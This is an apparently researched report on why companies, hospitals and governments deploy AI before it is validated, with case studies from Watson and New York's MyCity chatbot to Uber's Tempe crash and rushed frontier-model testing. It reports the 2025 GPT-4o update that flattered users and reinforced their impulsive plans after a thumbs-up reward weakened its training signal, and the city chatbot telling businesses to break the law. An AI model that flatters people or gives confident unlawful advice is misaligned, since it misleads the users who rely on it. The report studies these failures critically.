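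Investors can also have good reason to reward AI announcements. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, a study of US companies from 2005 to 2018, reports that early adopters of AI gained significant benefits. If some announcements come before success and investors can't tell which ones, it is reasonable to pay a little more for shares in every company that makes one. That higher price also gives weaker companies a reason to make similar announcements.

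### From talk to deployment

These studies measured publicity, company statements, hiring, patents and share prices. None recorded whether a system was ready when it went into use or whether it hurt anyone, so none observed premature deployment. A company that talks about AI but hires nobody may deploy nothing, in which case only its investors suffer. If a company hired a hundred engineers and then launched an untested product, it would still count as sincere in Li's data.

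The findings could even count against the showcase explanation. Allbirds' share price surged without a live AI system, and if a few sentences to investors are enough to raise a company's share price, the company doesn't need to take on the cost and danger of running one.

But announcements alone don't satisfy everyone. In Staw and Epstein's study, companies that had adopted a fashionable technique gained more than publicity alone would have brought them. AI funds in the US paid attention to hiring, and long-term investors in China sold shares in companies that talked about AI more than they invested in it. Wen and Guo think visits to the companies helped those investors identify them. A chief executive who expects such a visit has a reason to have an AI system running.

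Whether that leads to good engineering or a premature launch probably depends on what the visitors ask. Checking whether a system is live is much easier than checking whether it works. If visitors ask only whether it is live, the incentive to talk about the system may become an incentive to deploy it too early.

Properly testing whether the prospect of publicity drives premature deployment would require launch dates for many AI systems, the evidence available at each launch about whether the system worked, and some measure of what the people who chose the dates stood to gain from publicity. The US government's inventory of its own AI systems includes some of the launch dates and evidence. For private companies, studies of how they talk about AI come closest to measuring the gain from publicity, but these studies don't include launch dates.

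## Why do hospitals, schools and governments adopt AI that has not been validated?

Public hospitals, schools and city governments depend on donors, voters, parents and budget officials rather than shareholders, and these people can't easily judge how well the institutions do their work. A school can show them an AI tutor this term, but better exam results may take years to appear and may have other causes. Sociologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their explanation doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest.

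### Adopting what a modern organisation is supposed to have

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations take up departments, procedures and technologies without good evidence that these improve the work because some practices become "myths". People take for granted that such a practice is the rational way to reach a goal. The belief may be true, but people no longer check it. Using an accepted technology makes an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern" and helps protect it from accusations of negligence, whether or not the technology is efficient.

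Ceremonial adoption means taking up a practice for the legitimacy it brings. Meyer and Rowan give the example of companies that commission economic analyses. Even if nobody reads or believes the analyses, they reassure investors, and managers can cite them after a failure as proof that they acted prudently. An AI system could do the same for a hospital board.

Practices that look good to outsiders often fit badly with daily work. Organisations get around this by decoupling, which means they keep the practice formally while staff carry on without it. Managers avoid inspection because it would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that public services avoid data about their effectiveness. Trustees and accreditors often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value. The problem should be worst where results are hardest to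 judge, as in schools, where it is hard to tell how much the school contributed to what its graduates know.

Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory and ended with a list of studies that might test it. They took no position on whether ceremony does harm overall, because people who have publicly committed to something often work hard to make it succeed. Recent evidence from hospitals fits the theory only partly. Most US hospitals with predictive AI said in a survey that they had evaluated most of their models for accuracy, so they don't seem to be avoiding evaluation, though a survey can't show how thorough those evaluations were.

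In the AlgoSoc opinion piece *The expectation game* (2026), Martijn Logtenberg, who studies AI in hospitals, still sees little mature AI changing medical work, although AI seems to be everywhere in government strategies and industry reports. Decoupling would produce this gap, but so would hospitals adopting AI slowly out of caution.

Private firms have similar difficulties. Researchers who studied ten custom-built AI projects at eight Italian firms found that managers' inflated expectations often clashed with users' concerns and with what the firms were ready to do. Shared visions of AI kept projects going despite limited results. Eight firms are too few to show how common this is, but the finding suggests that even a business that has to make a profit can continue a project when the evidence for it is weak.

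Decoupling can also make a showcase safer. If doctors ignore a hospital's celebrated AI system, the hospital wastes money but the system's mistakes don't reach patients. The danger is greater when people rely on a system that an organisation adopted for appearances, so it matters whether a professional checks the output before anyone acts on it.

### Copying other organisations

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from laws and funders. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same ideas in training and take them from job to job. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy others that seem successful. An organisation should be especially likely to copy when its goals are vague and it doesn't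 understand a technology well, as is often true of a school buying AI.

Copying can be sensible, because a small hospital can't test everything itself. It becomes misleading when the hospital counts other adopters as if each had tested the system separately. Suppose that a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a hospital's own trial gives the right verdict 70% of the time. If three hospitals run separate trials and all adopt the tool, the odds that it is good are

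(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93%.

If the second and third hospitals copied the first, the odds that the system works are 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. A fourth hospital sees three satisfied customers whether the others copied or ran their own tests, so it will be far too confident unless it asks what each of them tested.

### Watson at MD Anderson

IBM's Watson, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, became famous when it beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. In October 2013, MD Anderson (2013), a leading cancer centre in Houston, announced that it was using Watson to build an Oncology Expert Advisor. It said the tool would help doctors plan treatment, starting with leukaemia, match patients with clinical trials, and give doctors elsewhere in its network immediate access to the centre's expertise. A month later, MD Anderson's *The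 future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) told patients that the centre's doctors would "soon" be using the tool.

At that point the centre had a prototype, which it had spent a year developing with IBM. It showed the prototype at a news conference for its Moon Shots programme, a campaign against cancer that relied heavily on donations. Donors and the press were a natural audience, and IBM also gained from the association with a famous hospital.

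The University of Texas System later audited the project. *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that it had cost more than $62.1 million. IBM's part began as a six-month, $2.4 million contract, which MD Anderson extended 12 times. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that the centre skirted the university system's purchasing rules.

The audit is weaker evidence about the software, because the auditors expressly declined to judge its scientific basis or effectiveness. IBM said the tool's advice agreed with experts' about 90% of the time. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a spokesperson called the pilot a success. But when IBM ended its support in 2016, it warned that the system was not ready for use in treating patients. By then, MD Anderson had also moved to a new electronic records system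 that the tool was not connected to.

MD Anderson never put the tool into clinical use, although people often cite the project as a failed deployment. It made a premature announcement and managed the money poorly. *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (The Cancer Letter, 2017) reports that Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the auditors it was donor-funded research. If so, stopping it was a legitimate result, but a research team should not promise patients that doctors will soon use something still in development. The event and the donors make a showcase motive plausible, but nobody has produced a document showing that MD Anderson started or continued the project for publicity.

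### Watson for Oncology

Hospitals did use a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. IBM promised to bring the judgement of leading specialists to hospitals without such specialists.

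Sloan Kettering's doctors trained the program largely on invented patients, from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, according to internal IBM documents that the health news site STAT obtained in 2018. Most published studies of the program measured how often it agreed with local doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, it agreed with a panel of specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A hospital in Copenhagen found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the program. Neither number measures whether patients did better. The program could agree with doctors on a poor treatment, or disagree because practice in New York differs from practice in Denmark.

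The documents also described multiple examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one, the program recommended giving a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. Sloan Kettering said the patient was invented for a test. STAT found no evidence that the program's advice had harmed a real patient, and doctors decided whether to follow it.

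In the documents, a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida complained to IBM that the hospital couldn't use the program for most cases. "We bought it for marketing", the doctor said, adding that the hospital had also hoped IBM would achieve its vision. The doctor was complaining privately to a supplier, and so had little reason to invent an unflattering motive. Other buyers may not have shared this motive, and a hospital in Copenhagen rejected the program after testing it and disliking the result.

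### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules, as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring city services together. At the launch event (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023), the commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, asked the chatbot how to start a restaurant, and it listed the steps. Adams said later in the event that the chatbot would give "accurate and correct" information because it drew only on pages the city trusted.

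Adams's reasoning was mistaken, but the mistake is easy to make. A chatbot of this kind typically searches a set of approved pages and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The search can miss the relevant page, and the model can misstate a page's contents or add something that isn't there. Restricting the sources therefore removes only one cause of error. An administration that didn't understand this could sincerely believe it had solved the accuracy problem.

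Little evidence of testing has survived. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the press release for the launch, reports that some business owners took part in usability tests of the new site. Such tests can show that a site is easy to use, but a shop owner who doesn't know the law can't tell whether the legal advice is right. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s...* (2025), the city's auditors later asked for records, and the technology office sent a one-page summary of a test in 2023. The auditors couldn't tell from it whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

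The press release also announced an AI action plan, under which the city would develop a framework for evaluating AI tools. The city launched its most visible AI tool that same day, before the framework existed. This looks like decoupling, in which an organization announces a responsible policy but carries on as usual. A kinder reading is that the city had to start somewhere and couldn't write the whole framework first. But even without a framework, it could have had its own lawyers check a few hundred answers.

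Officials wanted people to see the chatbot. They repeatedly called the city's work the first of its kind, and the transport commissioner said in the press release that the chatbot would help businesses and "illustrate the incredible power" of AI. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal...* (2024) quotes Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the tool with Kim's office. He recalled that the officials always asked, "How do we get to yes?", and worked through concerns without treating them as a reason to slow down.

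These remarks show that the city wanted publicity, but they don't prove that publicity was its main purpose. The city council had passed a law in 2022 calling for a single website for small businesses, whose owners struggled to find the rules they had to follow. We can reasonably infer that the desire for publicity led the city to skimp on testing, but this remains an inference.

In March 2024 The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, reported that New York City's AI chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It said they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the...*, reported that it also said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The city added a warning not to treat the answers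 as professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it could be used for such advice.

Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. He was defending iterative deployment, and the city did improve some answers after the reports. But tips and cash payments are among the first things a business owner might ask about, so city staff could have found these errors in an afternoon without involving the public. Los Angeles was more cautious. Its chatbots didn't use large language models, and the city closely curated their content.

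The auditors found in December 2025 that the chatbot was still unreliable. It refused to answer a question about business rubbish collection, then answered it fully when they asked again. Counting every question, the auditors put the accuracy rate for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The technology office had claimed more than 95%, but it had left some questions out of the total. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, so at the auditors' rates about 80 to 170 questions a month would not have received an accurate answer.

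The two sides also disagreed about how satisfied users were. Only 70 people rated an answer in those two months, and 50 of them were unhappy. The auditors reported this as 71% of ratings, while the technology office preferred to report it as about 2% of all questions. Neither figure is a good estimate of dissatisfaction, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating, and a missing rating doesn't mean the answer was right. The audit also had a political side, since the comptroller, Brad Lander, had run for mayor that year. The accuracy figures are more persuasive because they come from the technology office's own data.

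From the start, the city had called the chatbot a pilot and a "beta" (test version), but it was open to everyone and had no end date. In March 2025 the city expanded it to cover general government services, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to move it out of testing. It was a deployment under any useful definition, and a premature one, because the evidence never supported giving the public unsupervised legal information on matters such as wages and housing. Nobody checked the chatbot's answers before business owners read them, so it lacked the protection that doctors provided with Watson.

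In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, singled out the chatbot as an example of waste. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to...* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the beta test had ended. The chatbot's visibility had helped the previous mayor look modern, but it also made it easier for Mamdani to portray him as careless. By July, however, the new administration was starting to adopt AI itself, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). This fits Ruef and Markard's finding about other technologies, that hope for a whole field can easily survive the failure of one project.

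### Los Angeles schools and "Ed"

In March 2024 Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the US, introduced a chatbot called Ed. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, presented it as a personal assistant for students that would tell them and their parents about grades, attendance and school buses in about 100 languages, and direct each student to suitable lessons. The district began with students at about 100 schools.

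Little is publicly known about how the district tested Ed's answers. Ed's supplier, AllHere, was a small company that had previously made software for texting families about absences. The district agreed to pay AllHere up to $6 million for a much more ambitious product.

Carvalho promoted Ed at a launch event and at a national education technology conference the following month. Other districts were looking for examples to follow, so the first large one to offer every student an AI assistant could expect attention. But Carvalho also had practical reasons for adopting Ed, since families had to use many separate websites to follow a child's progress and many parents in Los Angeles don't speak English at home. The publicity suggests that he also wanted a showcase, but no internal document has confirmed this.

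AllHere ran out of money. In June, less than three months after the launch, it put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district switched off the chatbot, for which it had paid about $3 million. A former AllHere engineer said the company had broken the district's privacy rules in handling students' data. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the company had claimed $3.7 million in revenue for 2020 when it had earned about $11,000, and had exaggerated its list of school customers.

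Ed ran too briefly for outsiders to learn much about its performance, and none of this shows that it gave students bad answers. The district more clearly failed to vet its supplier adequately. It made a public commitment that depended on a company with weak finances and little experience of similar work. The alleged false customer list also shows how a dishonest supplier could exploit imitation by inventing customers to win over buyers who treat other customers as evidence. However, the alleged victims in the criminal case were investors, and there is no public evidence that the list persuaded Los Angeles to buy Ed.

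### Video surveillance at the Paris Olympics

France treated its use of AI at the 2024 Olympics as a legal experiment. A law of May 2023 allowed the authorities to run software on surveillance cameras at large public events until 31 March 2025. It banned facial recognition and required an independent committee to evaluate the results. The software could look for eight kinds of situation and was meant to alert officers to dangers they might miss on a wall of screens.

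Police and transport operators tried the software at Paris concerts in the spring before the Games, so they had some experience with it in realistic conditions. But Parliament had authorised all eight uses together, before anyone knew which would work.

The committee's report reached the interior minister in January 2025, and its findings varied greatly by type of event:

- **People entering closed areas:** This was the most successful use, particularly in transport stations, where a boundary is easy to define.
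- **People or vehicles going the wrong way:** The results were also fairly good.
- **Crowd density:** Results depended on the place and camera angle, and the software struggled to count people when there were many of them.
- **Sudden crowd movements:** These proved hard to define and detect.
- **Abandoned objects:** The software performed poorly. In one set of 270 alerts, 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff.
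- **Falls, fires and weapons:** The trials gave little reason to rely on the software for any of these.

Some of the system's weakest results were therefore in detecting dangers that had been used to justify it. A crowd crush or a weapon is a more persuasive reason for surveillance than a passenger walking through the wrong gate.

Before the report came out, Michel Barnier's government signalled in October 2024 that it intended to continue using the methods tried at the Games. In March 2025, after the report, Parliament voted to extend the experiment by two years. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April because it had little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then proposed another extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

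Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid evaluation or turn it into a ceremony. The French committee's evaluation was not a ceremony, since the committee did serious work and reported unflattering results. Yet the evaluation had little visible effect on whether the experiment continued. A more selective response would have kept the uses that worked and dropped the others.

The evidence for a showcase motive at the 2024 Paris Olympics is thin and indirect. The Games displayed French competence to the world, and French surveillance companies stood to gain a famous customer. But the government also had good reason to fear crowd disasters and terrorism, especially after the chaos outside the 2022 Champions League final near Paris, and those fears explain most of the same decisions.

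### Epic's sepsis model, the quiet alternative

Hospitals can also adopt unvalidated AI without much publicity. Epic's sepsis model calculates a risk score every few minutes from data already in a patient's record and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic promised earlier warning of sepsis, which can kill if treatment is delayed. It developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The model was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't easily check it.

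Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known external test in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

AUC describes how well a model ranks patients at all possible alert levels. A hospital also needs to know what happens at the level it has chosen. At the level used in Michigan, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was therefore

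843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%.

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 hospital stays it flagged, 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one real case. Doctors had already recognised many of those cases, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical use of the model and hadn't allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before switching it on. This is a fair point about the alert level, since a lower level would have caught more cases, though it would also have raised more false alarms. But changing the level can't improve the AUC, which already covers every level. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that used a more standard definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. The company also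 recommended training it on each hospital's data, which amounts to accepting that results from three health systems were not enough for all the others.

In 2024, another Michigan team found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across their whole stays. That fell to 53%, little better than guessing, when the team used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Because the model used doctors' orders, it may partly have been detecting that doctors were already worried.

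A poor predictor can still be useful in the right setting. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, researchers randomly chose the emergency patients for whom staff would see the model's alerts. Those patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner than the rest. The trial is good evidence for using the model in that department, where pharmacists were ready to respond, but it doesn't validate the model for every ward in the country.

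Epic's model spread mainly because it was convenient, and showcasing explains very little. Epic already ran the hospitals' records, so they had no new supplier to vet and no separate system to connect. This fits survey evidence that hospitals tend to get AI from their records supplier. In 2021, STAT reported that Epic had also offered hospitals financial rewards for using its algorithms. Hospitals didn't usually hold press conferences about the model, and there is no documented showcase motive.

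Coercive pressure, as DiMaggio and Powell describe it, probably contributed too. Since 2015, US hospitals have had to report to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, on how well they follow sepsis treatment rules. This gives a hospital a reason to install a sepsis alert even if nobody outside will admire it. Having an alert also shows that the hospital takes sepsis seriously, so legitimacy and convenience can both encourage adoption without a public launch.

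Errors may be harder to correct in AI systems that are adopted quietly than in those that are showcased. Anyone with a web browser could ask New York's chatbot about tips, and reporters exposed its errors within six months of the launch. Testing the sepsis model required thousands of patient records and researchers with permission to use them. Wong and colleagues published their results two and a half years after the first hospital stay in their data, and by then hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

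## What happens to safety testing when a launch or demo date is fixed?

Nobody can predict how long it will take to test an AI system, because nobody knows how many faults the testers will find or how hard those faults will be to fix. A launch date announced before testing is finished may therefore leave too little time. If a hospital's chief executive has promised a triage tool for 1 May and the testers find a serious fault on 20 April, the hospital has to postpone the launch or do less testing than it planned.

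### How a date can weaken testing

The obvious way to save time is to stop testing early, but this can make testers more likely to miss a dangerous fault than people expect. Suppose a team needs eight weeks on average to find such a fault, and is equally likely to find it in any week if it hasn't already. Its chance of finding the fault within *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−*t*/8), which is about 96% for six months of testing but only 12% for one week.

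Extra testers can make up for some of the lost time. Eight teams working for one week would have a 63% chance of finding the fault, as long as they didn't all look in the same places. But some faults only appear with time. For example, a hospital can't learn in a week whether nurses will trust the tool too much after three months.

A team can also finish on time by testing less. It might leave out children, or patients who arrive at night, because their records take longer to collect. The tool then passes tests that look complete, and a board that sees only the result may not notice that some patients were left out.

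A fixed date also makes warnings easier to overrule. Once the invitations have gone out, the burden of proof may shift from the developers, who normally have to show that the tool is ready, to the testers who doubt it. Testers who have only a vague sense that something is wrong rarely persuade anyone to cancel the event.

Developers may even change the system to suit the event. A triage tool that keeps prompting a nurse to check its ranking makes for a halting demo. The vendor can reduce the prompts to make the demo smoother, but then more of the tool's mistakes go uncorrected. Earlier test results may also no longer apply, because they came from a different version.

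RAND found that successful federal demonstrations tended not to have tight deadlines imposed from outside, but its 24 cases can't show exactly how deadlines affected testing. The records of one fatal car crash are much more detailed.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

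The most reliable account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's data, so they could reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
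| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
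| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. The software also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and Uber trained them for it.

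When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it was designed to wait one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second, in which the car travelled about 19 metres. The car then braked hard only if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

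Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. This was a real concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the figures don't show how many followed unnecessary braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but concluded that withholding hard braking just because a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

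### The missing safeguards

An experimental car is bound to make mistakes, so its safety depends on what happens after a mistake. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

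Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, an independent British research centre, restaged the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

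That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. Attention tends to drift more as the system improves, and Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

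Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Uber said the tablet made recording easier and the change let it run more cars. A second person might have noticed the operator's phone. A supervisor might have noticed it too, because every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

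The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience doing so, and was therefore responsible both for getting the cars on the road and for deciding whether they should be there.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in each car and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. It had also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. Uber and Volvo solved the radar conflict within nine months of the crash and could have tried to solve it earlier, though hindsight makes such fixes look easier than they were.

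### "Dara's ride"

Uber cited false alarms, incompatible equipment and the number of cars it could run in its explanations to the NTSB, but journalists reported another possible motive. According to the New York Times, as summarised in Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, staff were anxious to impress the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride planned for April 2018. He had considered closing the self-driving division. The cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles in California. Differences in roads and in definitions of an intervention can hardly explain a gap that large.

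Later in 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. According to its sources, staff talked about "Dara's ride", and the division's leaders were also planning a big public demonstration for the end of the year. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at that demonstration. Two days later, several engineers emailed that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

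These two changes are hard to separate because a less sensitive car gives a smoother ride. As *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains, a car can't brake for everything its sensors might have seen, so engineers have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Suppose the software brakes hard 100 times for shadows and leaves for every time it brakes for a person. If engineers make it ignore all 101, passengers will notice the smoother ride immediately, but they could travel for months before the car meets a person it should have braked for.

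The engineers gave a different reason in their email. They wrote that it was better to suppress sudden manoeuvres because these could themselves cause accidents if the operator and other drivers weren't paying attention. They were writing to colleagues, not the public, and their explanation agrees with what Uber later told the NTSB. The "bad experience" limit was for the year-end demonstration rather than Khosrowshahi's ride. In the same month, according to the NTSB, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development, which suggests that the team did not care only about display.

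Some employees told Business Insider that their leaders wanted to make Khosrowshahi believe the car was further along than it was. Others blamed poor communication, with one team not knowing that another had disabled a feature. At a staff meeting after the article appeared, the division's head, Eric Meyhofer, dismissed it as sensational. Khosrowshahi said the article didn't truly reflect the division, but admitted that "we have screwed up" (Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*).

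Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that five days before the crash, a manager, Robbie Miller, warned the division's executives that the software was dangerous and the operators were poorly trained. Fortune (2018) quotes Miller's complaint that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". Because only five days passed, the timing doesn't prove that anyone overruled Miller, but the company had time to take the cars off the road while someone checked the warning.

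Uber had also planned to open a driverless car service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018), and it had little time to catch up with Waymo and General Motors. Uber's total test mileage rose from one million miles in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash. The planned ride may have made the team less willing to tolerate false alarms, but Uber's wish to drive more miles with the same staff better explains why it used a single operator.

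### Bard and GPT-4o

Chatbot developers face similar conflicts, but no accident investigator has examined their records, so journalists have had to rely mostly on employees' accounts. In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Google's publicity included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

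Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees had tested Bard before its release and found dangerous answers, including plane-landing advice that would lead to a crash. One employee called it "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, reportedly overruled a risk assessment in which members of her team said Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate.

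Google opened Bard on 21 March to users in the US and UK who joined a waiting list, and told them it was an experiment that could make mistakes. If the Bloomberg report is right, testing had already found the problems, and the dispute was about what to do with the results. The waiting list and the warnings reduced the danger, but neither would have corrected Bard's advice on landing a plane.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the test results. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member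 of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests had been sufficient but hadn't been done in the best way.

OpenAI's assessment, published in August, rated the model's overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release under its rules. So rushing the tests doesn't seem to have led OpenAI to release a model that its own rules prohibited. The early party invitation is more worrying, because it suggests that managers didn't seriously expect the tests to change the date.

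### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, instead of the months they once had. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers were getting less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

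Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Automation could help. In the earlier example, searching ten times as fast would raise the chance of finding the fault in one week from 12% to 71%. But automated tests are best at finding the kinds of fault that people already know how to test for. METR, an outside group, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, so the model might be more capable than its results suggested.

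OpenAI had said it would train special versions of its models to find out how much help they could give someone trying to misuse them, for instance in biology. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for such tests and that it had described its own openly.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to free users of its app, but did not publish the model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Before then, Google had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international commitments on AI safety.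 Google said that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

For three weeks, users and researchers had to take Google's word about the testing, though a late document doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor. As with New York's chatbot, calling the release experimental made little difference, because almost anyone could use it.

### An update that nobody announced

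On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's checks.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on several measures, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks the new measure and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

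Before the launch, most of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judged the model's behavior by talking to it, said that it felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update.

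OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals were so different from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when metrics looked good.

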